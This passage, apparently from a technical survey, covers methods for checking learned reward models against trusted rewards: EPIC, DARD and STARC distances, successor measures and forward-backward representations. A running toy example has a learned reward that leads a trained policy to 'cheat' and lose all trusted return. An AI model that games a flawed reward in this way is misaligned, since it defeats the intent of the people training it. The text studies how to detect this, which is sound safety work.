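EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). This Pearson distance does not depend on the scale of either reward. It ranges from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for exact opposition, and equals the sine of half the angle between the two centred rewards.

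The example's rewards depend only on the present state, so the canonical form reduces to γR(s′) minus a constant. Every step of the 98% policy leads into B or C. The trusted reward is higher in B and the learned reward is higher in C, so the correlation is −1 and the EPIC distance is 1, the maximum. If the data instead contain waiting and working but no cheating, every step leads into A or B, the correlation is +1, and the distance is 0.

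The guarantee that Gleave and colleagues prove depends on coverage in the same way. Converted to the scale used here, the regret from following the learned reward's optimal policy is at most

16 K ‖R‖₂ D

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ is the length of the trusted reward vector. K is the largest ratio, over all time steps and transitions, between how often either reward's optimal policy makes a transition and how often the coverage data contain it. The cheating policy always moves from A to C on its first step, and that move makes up 0.2% of the 98% policy's data, so K is 500. With ‖R‖₂ at about 1, the distance would have to be below roughly 0.00001 to guarantee a regret under 0.1.

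In practice the distance was more informative than the bound. Gleave and colleagues tested it on PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They fitted neural reward models in four ways, computed each model's distance from the true reward, and trained new policies on it. They also wrote a reward by hand, called "Mirage", to make the method fail. It equals the true reward except near a spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal.

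| Reward | EPIC distance, random data | EPIC distance, expert data | EPIC distance, mixed data | True reward per episode after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
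| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

For the four learned models, the distance distinguished good models from bad on all three data sets and predicted returns in a second maze with the wall moved. Mirage looked nearly perfect on random data and on expert data because neither policy often went near the false goal. Its flaw showed only on the mixture, where the expert's moves carried the point round the wall and the random moves took it off the direct route.

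The two adversarial models show why an evaluator should not rely on the policy that came with a reward. The policies trained alongside these rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, matching a policy trained on the true reward, but policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call this a relearning failure and study it in tabular and continuous control tasks. EPIC gave both models large distances from the true reward without any retraining.

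### DARD: staying close to possible transitions

EPIC's canonical form pairs states at random, so it uses rewards for transitions that cannot happen, such as a jump from C to B. This makes the result independent of the environment, but a learned reward may give such jumps any value because its training data contains none of them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the problem using a reward that is correct, up to shaping, on every possible transition and random noise on the rest. Policies trained on this reward are excellent, but its EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.64 in Bouncing Balls, a simulated navigation task.

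Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws next states from a model of the environment instead:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC. The last term can still pair S′ with an S″ that does not follow it. For the step from A to B, S′ may be C while S″ is B, so the formula again uses a reward for jumping from C to B. Such pairs are at least closer to real transitions than random pairs are.

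DARD gives the noisy reward a distance of 0. It also did better than EPIC on neural reward models. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, a model fitted to reward labels trained policies with an average return of 82.3, while one fitted to preferences trained policies with an average return of only 32.8. On random data, EPIC put the preference model closer to the true reward, at 0.165 against 0.182 for the label model. DARD ordered them correctly, at 0.064 for the preference model and 0.050 for the label model, but a gap that small is little indication of a 60% lower return. Replacing the simulator with a learned transition model changed the distances little except in Reacher with expert data, where errors in the transition model made both reward models look better than they were.

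Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly when nearby transitions have almost the same reward, for example when a robot moves in tiny steps and the reward is its distance from a goal. The canonical form compares each transition's reward with those of its neighbours, so when these rewards hardly differ, noise in the reward model dominates. Wulfe and colleagues don't prove a regret bound for DARD. Skalse and colleagues later showed that impossible transitions can give two reward functions a positive DARD distance even when both rank all policies identically.

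### STARC: bounds on regret from both sides

In the same paper, Skalse and colleagues defined a whole family of distances, called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics. Each has three parts:

1. a linear canonical form that is identical for two rewards exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and redistribution over next states;
2. a norm, or measure of length, by which to divide the canonical reward and so remove its scale;
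3. a distance between the two rescaled rewards.

EPIC and DARD do not belong to the family, because their canonical forms remove shaping but not redistribution.

A STARC distance d limits the damage from any policy change that the learned reward favours. If the learned reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d

where J is the trusted return, the maximum and minimum run over all policies, and U is a constant that depends on the environment but not on the rewards. Gleave and colleagues had bounded regret relative to ‖R‖₂. Skalse and colleagues object that ‖R‖₂ can be huge when policies differ very little in return, so a loss that is small by that standard may be nearly everything there was to lose. There is also a lower bound. For some pair of policies that the learned reward ranks in this way, the loss is at least L × (max J − min J) × d, with L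 another positive constant.

Both bounds come from the geometry of the polytope. If a move from one policy to another raises the learned return, and the angle θ between the projected rewards is at most 90°, the move can lower the trusted return by at most its length times the length of the projected trusted reward times sin θ. No move can be longer than the polytope's diameter, which gives the upper bound. The lower bound holds because the polytope has some thickness in every direction of the space it occupies, so there is always room for a move of a certain length in the direction where the two rewards disagree most. Any other distance with both properties can differ from a STARC metric only by constant factors.

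EPIC cannot give a lower bound on regret, because it does not depend on the environment. As Gleave and colleagues note, if the next state is random whatever the system does, all policies have the same return and no reward can cause regret. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment, but a distance computed in one environment then carries no guarantee for another.

The lower bound covers every pair of policies, including pairs that no training run would produce. A learned reward that ranks the best policy first and misorders only terrible ones will still have a STARC distance well above zero. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is strong. A small distance is therefore good evidence that a reward is safe to optimise, but a large one is weaker evidence that training will go wrong.

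The STARC paper compared 223 distances, both STARC metrics and others, on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in environments with 32 states and 4 actions. In this experiment, it measured regret only for optimal policies. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC metric using the same norm, rising to 0.873 with a different norm. The choice of norm mattered far more for EPIC's canonical form, where one combination of norms lowered the correlation to 0.052.

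A second test used hand-written rewards in the continuous Reacher task. The metric, which ranges from 0 to 2, ranked them in the expected order, from a shaped copy of the true reward to the true reward's exact negative. But it gave the shaped copy a distance of 0.90 instead of the correct 0, and the negative a distance of 1.71 instead of 2. Skalse and colleagues attribute the first error to sampling noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute differences. Estimates like these can rank reward models, but an evaluator could not use them in the regret bound.

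### Policy evaluation and where successor measures could help

The canonical form behind the best results, Value-Adjusted Levelling, uses the values of one fixed policy as the potential. On the scale used here, where V(s) is the policy's value from state s, it satisfies

(1 − γ) C(R)(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the advantage of action a, or how much better it is to take a once than to follow the policy throughout. Any fixed policy will do, including a uniformly random one. In the original example (without waiting), under the working policy, the advantage of cheating in A is −0.9 for the trusted reward and 0.27 for the learned one, and every other advantage is 0. Dividing each vector of advantages by its length leaves −1 and +1, so the two rewards are exact opposites under this metric.

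For a language model that gives one response to each prompt, this canonical form is the response's score minus the average score of a reference policy's responses to the same prompt. Subtracting this average removes the per-prompt constant that preference data leave undetermined.

Longer tasks require policy evaluation to compute V for every new reward. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that this partly defeats the purpose, since evaluating a policy can take about as much computation as training one.

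Successor measures would remove most of the repeated cost. Both Q and V are averages of the reward over a successor measure, so

Q(s, a) − V(s) = Σ [M(s, a, x) − M(s, x)] R(x)

where x runs over state-action pairs and M(s, x) is the average of M(s, a, x) over the policy's own actions in s. The bracket does not depend on the reward. An evaluator could learn it once, for one policy, and then put any number of reward models into canonical form by a weighted sum. With successor features, the same quantity is the difference between two feature vectors multiplied by the reward weights.

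Skalse and colleagues write V in this form in a proof, but their procedure for large environments learns V separately for each reward. The saving therefore follows from the algebra, but their experiments do not test it. Errors in M may also be a problem when a single action has little long-run effect, because Q and V are then nearly equal, and errors too small to matter for either may obscure the difference between them.

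### Sparse data and later tests

Logged data usually contain only a small fraction of all conceivable transitions, and sometimes the rewards are known only for those transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues show that EPIC removes shaping less reliably when transitions are missing. In an eight-state example, they applied random shaping to a constant reward 1,000 times. A perfect canonical form would have returned the same value every time, and EPIC did so with complete data. The standard deviation of its results was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

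Nyanhongo and colleagues' Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) uses seven averages, while EPIC and DARD use three, and it computes most of them from states that follow one another in the data. Like the other canonical forms, it cancels shaping completely when all the rewards it needs are available. When some are missing, the worst-case error left by shaping is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. However, they measure that error relative to a ceiling that rises with the number of terms in the formula, which favours SRRD, so their experiments are better evidence than this comparison.

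One experiment compared a reward with its shaped copy in 20 × 20 grid worlds, using separate samples from each, so the correct distance was 0. SRRD approached 0 with less data than DARD or EPIC. When the system could move only to neighbouring cells, which kept coverage below 10%, EPIC did hardly better than correlating the rewards directly, without first putting them in canonical form.

Another experiment covered seven domains, including StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records. Nyanhongo and colleagues obtained reward functions from the behaviour of different agents, some by inverse reinforcement learning and some by hand, and used each distance to identify the agent each reward belonged to. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of domain and reward type, and more accurate than DARD in 24. The margin was sometimes large. In a drone combat simulation,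 SRRD reached 78.3% accuracy, DARD 65.1% and EPIC 63.7%. On the hospital records, every method scored between 53% and 64%. Identifying the agent behind a reward is different from predicting what a policy trained on that reward will do, so these results support SRRD more as a measure of similarity than as a test of safety.

The learned rewards in all these experiments come from control tasks, games and patient records, and none of the four papers applies its distance to a reward model for text. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) recommends such distances for offline evaluation when a data set with ground-truth rewards is available, and advises against relying on any single kind of evaluation.

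### Low error on the data and high regret

Reward models are normally trained to minimise their error on a data set, without converting the rewards to a canonical form. Whether a low error guarantees low regret depends on whether the data or the error target is chosen first.

If the data distribution is fixed and covers everything policies can do, a low enough error guarantees low regret. The regret is at most the error in the best policy's return plus the error in the chosen policy's return. Each of these errors is at most √(κε), where ε is the mean squared error and κ is the occupancy ratio. In data from the 98% policy, κ is about 1 for working and 50 for cheating. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, ε must therefore be below about 0.00015. The learned reward's ε is 0.035, more than 200 times as large.

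If the data can vary, a fixed error target, however strict, does not guarantee that the policy maximising the learned reward will perform well. For example, a learned reward that is correct in A and B but gives C a score of 1.2 has a mean squared error of 1.44 times the share of the data that comes from C. This error is 0.0001 if the data-collecting policy cheats in about one run in 13,000. The data still cover every state, but the policy that maximises the learned reward cheats every time and loses all of the available trusted return. Mirage is the same case in a simulator.

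Penalising the policy for moving away from a reference policy does not restore the guarantee. Suppose the reference policy collected the data and cheats in one run in 10,000, and the penalty strength τ is 0.1. If the learned reward is correct in A and B but gives C a score of 2.27, the best policy under the penalised objective cheats 90% of the time, although the error on the data is less than 0.0005. A stronger penalty lowers the rate of cheating for this reward. But as cheating becomes rarer in the data, the score needed to overcome a given penalty rises only logarithmically, so the error it causes on the data shrinks towards zero. For any fixed τ, there are therefore a reference policy and a learned reward for which the error is arbitrarily small and the best policy almost always cheats.

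## Forward-backward representations: policies and values for any reward

An evaluator usually cares most about the policy that training on the learned reward would produce, which neither a panel of known policies nor a distance between rewards identifies. A forward-backward (FB) representation estimates that policy directly. It consists of two learned functions, F and B, which together approximate the successor measures of a family of policies. The family contains a good policy for each of a wide range of rewards. Touati and Ollivier introduced FB representations in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) for systems that receive their reward only after training.

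### The factorisation and the reward code

Each policy in the family has a code z, a list of d numbers, and we write the policy as π_z. Let ρ(x) be the share of the training data in state x. The FB model of the successor measure of π_z is

M(s, a, x) = F(s, a, z)·B(x) ρ(x)

F depends on the starting point and the policy, while B depends only on the state reached. (This B is a function, unrelated to state B in the three-state example.) If rewards also depend on actions, B takes the action as a second input.

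A reward r gets a code too, the average of B over the data, weighted by the reward:

z_r = E[B(x) r(x)]

Averaging r over the successor measure gives the Q-value of π_z:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, x) r(x) = F(s, a, z)·Σ ρ(x) B(x) r(x) = F(s, a, z)·z_r

This FB identity holds for any policy code z and any reward r, whether or not the two have anything to do with each other. Up to this point it is ordinary evaluation with successor features, and Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, show that F contains the successor features of a rescaled B. What FB adds is a rule that ties each policy to a reward:

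π_z(s) = argmaxₐ F(s, a, z)·z

The policy π_z is meant to maximise the reward whose code is z. To find the policy for a reward r, one computes its code z_r and follows π_{z_r}.

The three-state example has an exact representation. Let B(x) be a list with 1/ρ(x) in the position for state x and zeros elsewhere. Then F is a row of the successor measure, and the code of a reward is the list of its values. This gives z_learned = (0, 0.9, 1.2) and z_trusted = (0, 1, 0). From A, F is (0.1, 0.9, 0) for working and (0.1, 0, 0.9) for cheating. The products of F with z_learned are 0.81 for working and 1.08 for cheating, so the policy selects cheating. With z_trusted, the products are 0.9 and 0, so the policy selects working.

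F needs z as an input because later actions depend on the policy. If the system can also wait in A, F for waiting one step is (0.19, 0.81, 0) if the policy's next action is to work and (0.19, 0, 0.81) if it is to cheat.

### The optimality theorem

Touati and Ollivier prove that if the factorisation and the rule for π_z both hold exactly for every z, the policy with code z_r is optimal for any bounded reward r, and its Q-values are F(s, a, z_r)·z_r. The FB identity implies that these are the policy's Q-values under r, and the rule for π_z makes the policy always take the action with the highest one. A policy that is greedy with respect to its own Q-values is optimal.

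The theorem also requires that the data cover every state the policies can reach, and that the reward code be averaged over the same data used to train F and B. An exact representation exists in a finite environment when d is at least the number of state-action pairs, but in a continuous environment a finite d gives only an approximation, which works better for some rewards than for others.

The errors caused by approximate representations can be bounded. Suppose that, from every start, the product F·B differs from the correct density by at most ε on average over the data. It follows directly from the identity that the estimated value of a given policy is wrong by at most ε times the largest absolute reward. Touati and Ollivier prove that the recommended policy falls short of the best one by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward, and that F·z differs from the best policy's value by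 at most 2ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and rewards no larger than 1, the limit on the error in evaluating a given policy is 0.01, much tighter than the limits of 0.3 on the recommended policy's shortfall and 0.2 on the error in the best policy's value.

### The training loss

Training uses transitions without rewards. The successor measure of π_z obeys the Bellman equation

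M(s, a, x) = (1 − γ) 1[s = x] + γ E[M(s′, a′, x)]

where 1[s = x] is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action of π_z in s′. Dividing by ρ(x) and substituting the FB product gives the error to minimise:

F(s, a, z)·B(x) − γ F̄(s′, a′, z)·B̄(x) − (1 − γ) 1[s = x]/ρ(x)

The bars mark frozen copies of the two functions, which the algorithm treats as constants. The algorithm squares this error and averages it over transitions (s, a, s′) and over states x drawn independently from the same data.

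The last term looks unusable, because two independent draws from a continuous space almost never coincide and nobody knows ρ. But averaging over x multiplies each term by ρ(x), which cancels the 1/ρ(x), and only x = s contributes. After expanding the square and collecting everything that training cannot change into a constant, the loss is

L = E[(F(s, a, z)·B(x) − γ F̄(s′, a′, z)·B̄(x))²] − 2(1 − γ) E[F(s, a, z)·B(s)] + constant

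The first part makes predictions from successive states agree, but setting F and B to zero everywhere would also achieve that. The second part prevents this by raising the predicted visits from each state to itself. Touati and colleagues count visits from the next state onwards and omit the factor 1 − γ, so their second part contains B(s′).

One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of transitions, an independent batch of states x, and a batch of random codes z.
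2. For each transition, choose a′ using the frozen F, favouring actions with a high F̄(s′, a′, z)·z.
3. Adjust F and B to reduce L, plus a penalty that keeps the components of B uncorrelated and of unit size. Without the penalty, F could grow while B shrank, leaving their product unchanged.
4. Move the frozen copies slightly towards the new F and B.

If actions are continuous, a separate policy network learns to choose the action that maximises F·z.

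State C makes up 1.8% of the data from the policy that works 98% of the time, so the correct density for staying in C is 1/0.018, or about 55.6. When the sampled transition is from A to C and x is C, the target for cheating in A is therefore 0.9 × 55.6 = 50. If the network predicts 20, the step raises that prediction. But only about one pair in 28,000 combines this transition with this x, so F may learn the consequences of cheating slowly.

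Di Ventura and colleagues call this kind of training "pseudo reward-free". No task supplies a reward, but each random z serves as an invented one that the network learns to maximise. F and the policies it describes depend on each other, so training may not converge. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a one-step variant of the algorithm.

### Estimating regret from two reward codes

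The FB identity can be applied to any pairing of policy and reward, so an evaluator can find the policy derived from the learned reward and compute its value under the trusted reward. Evaluating both rewards' policies under both rewards gives four values. In each calculation, a is the first action of the policy being evaluated, and if there are several starting states, the evaluator averages the values over them.

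| | Value under learned reward | Value under trusted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Policy recommended by learned reward | F(s, a, z_learned)·z_learned = 1.08 | F(s, a, z_learned)·z_trusted = 0 |
| Policy recommended by trusted reward | F(s, a, z_trusted)·z_learned = 0.81 | F(s, a, z_trusted)·z_trusted = 0.9 |

The regret is the difference between the two entries on the right, 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. The two rewards do not need a common scale, because both entries use the trusted reward. Touati and Ollivier's general bound for a policy chosen with an approximate reward is twice the largest error in the reward, plus FB's error. The largest error here is 1.2, so the bound is at least 2.4, although no policy can lose more than 0.9.

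The table follows from the FB identity, but no published experiment appears to have filled it in for a learned reward and checked the result. The nearest work is *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), which applies FB representations to offline preference-based reinforcement learning. Like other work on zero-shot reinforcement learning, standard FB experiments treat the reward as correct, so they test only the case in which the learned and trusted rewards are the same. According to *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025), the field's main assumption is that the reward is fully known. This assumption is convenient for testing a learned reward, because ordinary training also treats the reward as correct.

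Two details matter more for this use than for control. Some implementations rescale z to a fixed length, which is harmless when choosing a policy, but the code on the right of the product must keep its original length, or the regret will be in the wrong units. Unless the task can end early, it also helps to subtract the learned reward's average before coding it, because FB's error bounds grow with the size of the reward.

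The upper-right entry, the trusted value of the learned reward's policy, pairs a policy with a reward it was not built for. Choosing actions requires only F(s, a, z)·z, the matched case in which the policy and reward share the same z. Touati and colleagues therefore add a second loss that concentrates accuracy on this case. They train their successor-feature models on the matched case alone because this improved performance. These models may choose actions well and still give poor estimates of the upper-right entry, which regret depends on. FB also keeps the full loss, so it learns the mismatched products too, though with less emphasis.

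The same entry can also jump when the learned reward barely changes. If the learned reward for C is 0.91, the system cheats and the trusted value is 0, but if it is 0.89, the system works and the trusted value is 0.9. Touati and Ollivier point out that F is not continuous in z for this reason. A neural network will tend to smooth over such a jump. When the two entries on the left are nearly equal, the recommended policy is therefore uncertain and the estimated regret is unreliable.

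Trusted labels are often few, which also adds sampling error. Touati and Ollivier's bound on the resulting loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so halving the bound takes four times as many labels. When labels are scarce and the FB model is good, they suggest fitting a reward model to the labels. This is risky for an evaluator because the trusted reward would then be another learned reward with its own faults.

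The table describes unlimited optimisation. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) notes that the FB rule may produce only deterministic policies. These suffice for an ordinary reward but are generally suboptimal when the objective is not a weighted sum of the occupancies, as in training with a penalty for deviating from a reference policy. In the earlier example with τ = 1, the system cheats only 2.6% of the time, so its regret is about 0.02, but the table would still show 0.9.

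### Separating FB's errors from the reward's

A policy chosen by FB can do badly under the trusted reward because either the learned reward or FB is wrong. Di Ventura and colleagues divide the error of zero-shot methods into inference, reward and approximation errors, all of which can arise even when the reward supplied is correct. One cause, according to *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that F must extrapolate to actions missing from the fixed data set it learns from. A learned reward may also have a code unlike any sampled in training. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the policy as approximately optimal only if the code lies within the training distribution.

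FB can make large errors even when the reward is correct. *Proto Successor Measure* (Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues, 2024) tested FB on a point mass that had to reach one of four corners. FB's average score was 898 for the top left, 517 for the bottom left, 275 for the top right and 19 for the bottom right. If an evaluator had compared a learned reward for one corner with a trusted reward for another, they might have blamed the learned reward for a failure that came from the representation.

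The control is to run both recommended policies in the real environment or a reliable simulator, score the states they visit with both rewards, and compare the four averages with the table. Three patterns are informative:

- If the real averages differ from the predicted ones, F and B misjudge where the policies go, and the predicted regret is unreliable.
- If the learned reward's policy earns less learned reward than the other policy does, FB has failed to optimise the learned reward. Suppose its policy waits in A forever. Its trusted return is 0, which looks like a terrible reward model, but its learned return is also 0, when working would earn 0.81.
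- If the predictions match and the learned reward's policy earns more learned reward but less trusted reward, the two rewards really do disagree about these policies. The fault lies with the learned reward.

Checking for the second pattern requires no real runs. In an exact table, the policy for each reward has the highest value of any policy under that reward, so a predicted table that breaks this rule shows an error in FB. As a remedy for codes outside the training distribution, Touati and Ollivier suggest trying a set of codes closer to that distribution and keeping the one with the highest F(s, a, z)·z_r.

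Real runs cannot rule out a false pass. If FB never learned that cheating leads to C, both codes may recommend working. The predictions would then match the runs and the regret would be 0, but a system trained on the learned reward would cheat. This is a practical concern because FB models trained on data with poor coverage can collapse to a few policies. For at least some learned rewards, the evaluator should also train a policy in the ordinary way and compare its return under the learned reward with that of FB's policy. If the trained policy scores much higher, FB has missed behavior that the learned reward encourages.

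### Experiments, from mazes to a humanoid

Touati and Ollivier first tested FB on two mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game Ms. Pacman. With a large enough d, FB matched algorithms trained specifically to reach goals. It also handled tasks specified after training, such as reaching a target while avoiding forbidden places, by adding and subtracting the codes of individual states.

In a broader comparison, Touati and colleagues tested FB against ten successor-feature methods on 13 tasks in four simulated environments: a maze, a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and a quadruped. Each method learned from three existing data sets, except one that could use only one of them, and they ran ten random seeds per setting. The codes had 50 numbers, or 100 in the maze. Outside the maze, 10,000 reward samples specified each task.

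On average, FB reached 81% of the performance of TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that was trained separately on each task with the same data and full access to the rewards. On the best data set, FB reached 85%. The runner-up, which used features that vary smoothly along the environment's transitions, averaged 74%. FB's results are impressive for a method that does no training on the task, but an average shortfall of 19% with correct rewards would be a large error in a measurement of regret. An evaluator who compared FB's policy for the learned reward with a TD3 policy for the trusted reward would attribute that shortfall to the reward model. Using FB for both policies removes some of the bias, though the point-mass results show that the shortfall can differ greatly between rewards.

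Later work applied FB to behavioural foundation models, which learn many behaviours in advance and then produce one in response to a reward, a goal or an example. The leading case is a simulated humanoid with a 358-dimensional state and 69-dimensional actions, described in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025). Random exploration seldom produces useful movement because the humanoid falls over so easily, so Tirinzoni and colleagues also trained on 8,902 recorded human motions, about 29 hours in total, without action or reward labels.

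The FB-CPR algorithm gives each recorded motion a code by averaging B over its states. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the states in a motion from those visited by the policy with the same code. The policy then maximises F·z plus a bonus for visiting states that the discriminator classifies as coming from the recording. Training alternated between acting in the simulator, for 30 million steps in total, and updating the networks.

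The tests used 45 rewards, 50 target poses and 990 motions kept out of training. On the reward tasks, FB-CPR achieved 61% of the performance of TD3, which trained from scratch on each reward. A larger version, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, achieved 72%. Across all three kinds of task, the smaller model averaged 73.4% of the best specialised algorithm's performance. Producing a policy from a reward and running it took about 12 seconds, which is fast enough to screen many reward models.

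Fifty people also compared video clips of FB-CPR and TD3. On the reward tasks, they judged the two about equally successful, although TD3 earned more reward. They found FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 more human-like in 4%. Tirinzoni and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewards leaving part of the desired behaviour unspecified and the imitation bonus filling in that part.

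The bonus is an advantage for controlling a humanoid, but it can hide faults when checking a reward, because it keeps the policy away from the strange behaviour that ordinary training on the same reward would produce. FB-CPR also does worst on movements far from the recordings, such as those on the ground, and a faulty reward may well favour unusual movements. The FB identity still gives the value of whatever policy F describes, but that policy no longer maximises the learned reward alone, so its regret may be lower than that of a policy trained without recordings.

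### Proto successor measures and TD-JEPA

Two later methods keep the idea of learning long-run visits for many policies and change how they represent them. Agarwal and colleagues start from the fact that the Bellman equation for visits is linear. The successor measures of all policies therefore satisfy one system of linear equations, and we can write each of them as

M = Φw + b

where Φ and b are the same for every policy and only the weights w differ. In the three-state example without waiting, every occupancy from A is (0.1, 0.9, 0) + w(0, −0.9, 0.9), where w is the probability of cheating. Occupancies cannot be negative, so w must lie between 0 and 1. The learned return is 0.81 + 0.27w, which is highest at w = 1, and the trusted return there is 0.

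The method learns Φ and b from randomly generated policies, each of which assigns an arbitrary fixed action to every state. Because this phase involves no maximisation, it avoids the overestimated values that can destabilise FB. A search then finds the weights with the highest return among those that keep all visits non-negative. An evaluator could fill in the same two-by-two table by searching once for each reward. They could also search for the lowest trusted return among policies whose learned return is close to the maximum, to see how much depends on which policy training happens to find. Agarwal and colleagues test neither use.

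*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) changes what the network predicts. One encoder summarises the present state, and another, ψ, summarises states to describe rewards. A predictor then learns the long-run average of ψ over the states that π_z will visit. These averages are successor features, but the method also learns ψ itself, and it codes a new reward by regressing it onto ψ. Separate encoders help because controlling a robot may require joint velocities while its reward depends only on which room it is in.

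The table compares both methods with FB on four simulated domains, using physical measurements as input instead of images. Scores are averages over several tasks, with a maximum of about 1,000 per task.

| | FB, run by Agarwal and colleagues | Proto successor measure | FB, run by Bagatella and colleagues | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 595 | 689 | 812 | 785 |
| Cheetah | 586 | 626 | 673 | 689 |
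| Quadruped | 569 | 619 | 596 | 691 |
| Point mass | 427 | 514 | 513 | 479 |

The proto successor measure beat FB in all four domains, while TD-JEPA beat FB in two and lost to it in the other two. FB's own score on the walker differs by more than 200 points between the two papers, which is more than either method's advantage over FB in any domain. Bagatella and colleagues gave every method an explicit state encoder and tuned each over a similar range of settings. Their full comparison covered 65 tasks and 13 data sets. TD-JEPA's clearest gain came in the same four domains with images as input, where it averaged 629 against 456 for FB. In nine navigation and manipulation domains with physical measurements as input, FB succeeded 39% of the time and TD-JEPA 38%.

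These scores measure how well the chosen policies performed, but a regret estimate also depends on how accurately the method predicts their values. Bagatella and colleagues prove that, in a finite world with linear predictors, the squared error in estimated policy values, averaged over the family of policies, is at most twice the successor-measure loss for every reward vector of length at most one. The bound therefore covers mismatched pairs of policy and reward, as the regret table requires. But it is an average over policies, and the model's predictions may be among the least accurate for the policy that a faulty reward recommends.

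## Rewards that a finite forward-backward representation misjudges

In practice, FB representations use codes too short to match the successor measure exactly, so the optimality theorem does not cover them. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach prove that for some rewards, such a representation gives values with arbitrarily large errors.

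### Rewards with a code of zero

In a finite environment with n state-action pairs, the successor measure of a given policy is an n × n matrix M. Like the successor representation, M is the inverse of a matrix, so it turns every non-zero reward into a non-zero list of Q-values, and its rank (the number of independent directions it preserves) is n. The FB model replaces M with a product of matrices whose inner dimension is d, so the product has rank at most d and can match M exactly only if d is at least n.

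If d is smaller than n, the code reduces n reward values to d numbers, so at least n − d linearly independent rewards have a code of zero. Let r be one of them. Its predicted value is F(s, a, z)·0 = 0 for every policy and every starting state and action. But under every policy, including the optimal one, at least one of its real Q-values, M r, is nonzero. Multiplying r by 1,000 leaves the prediction at 0 and makes the error 1,000 times as large.

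With 1,000 state-action pairs and a code of 50 numbers, at least 950 independent rewards have a code of zero. In a continuous environment, an exact code would need infinitely many numbers, so a larger neural network cannot remove the error while the code's length d stays finite.

If rewards depend only on the state, then by the same argument the code must have one number per state, or three in the three-state example. Suppose d is 2 and the function B gives states B and C the same output, like the shared feature discussed earlier. In data from the 98% policy, a reward of 0 in A, −1 in B and 49 in C then has a code of zero, because state B is 49 times as common as state C and their contributions cancel. The predicted value is 0 for both working and cheating, while the real values are −0.9 and 44.1, respectively.

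This is a serious problem for checking a learned reward, because codes are linear in the reward. The codes of the learned and trusted rewards differ by the code of R̂ − R, so if that code is zero, FB gives both rewards the same code. Suppose the learned reward is 0.9 in state B and 4.9 in state C. It differs from the trusted reward by one tenth of the reward in the last paragraph. FB therefore gives the same policy for both rewards, and the estimated regret is 0. But a system trained on the learned reward would cheat, because under that reward cheating returns 4.41 and working returns 0.81, and it would lose the whole trusted return of 0.9.

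As the example shows, a large overestimate in a rare state can cancel out a slight underestimate in a common one. Optimisation selects for overestimates of this kind, so there is no reason to expect the errors of a learned reward to avoid the directions that the code drops. How often they fall there cannot be determined from the theorem and has to be measured.

### How much damage a short code does

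Arbitrarily large errors require arbitrarily large rewards. For rewards of limited size, the error depends on which directions the code drops. Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *SUAF* for one fixed reference policy. They study an action's delayed advantage, the part of its advantage that comes from later steps. They use a singular value decomposition to split the delayed advantage's dependence on the reward into independent components, and each component's singular value measures how strongly it affects the delayed advantage.

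Keeping the k components with the largest singular values gives the best rank-k approximation, both on average over random rewards and in the worst case. On the scale used here, a reward with a root-mean-square size of 1 can cause a root-mean-square error of at most γσ, where σ is the largest singular value left out. If the singular values fall quickly, a short code causes little error. In the three-state example without waiting, the delayed advantage in A depends only on the difference between the rewards in B and C, so a single number can represent it exactly, but the shared feature discards that difference.

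The bound is less reassuring for rare states, because it measures a reward's size as a root-mean-square average over the reference policy's future visits. For the 98% policy, state C accounts for 2% of those visits, so a reward of size 1 can be as high as 7 in C. The result also covers only a single policy, whereas FB has to use the same B for a whole family of policies.

Tang and colleagues also recommend leaving immediate rewards out of the compression. If the features must represent the whole advantage, including the difference in immediate reward between actions, the error for some rewards remains substantial until the rank is nearly full. An evaluator can avoid this by computing the immediate difference directly, since a learned reward function can be evaluated for any action.

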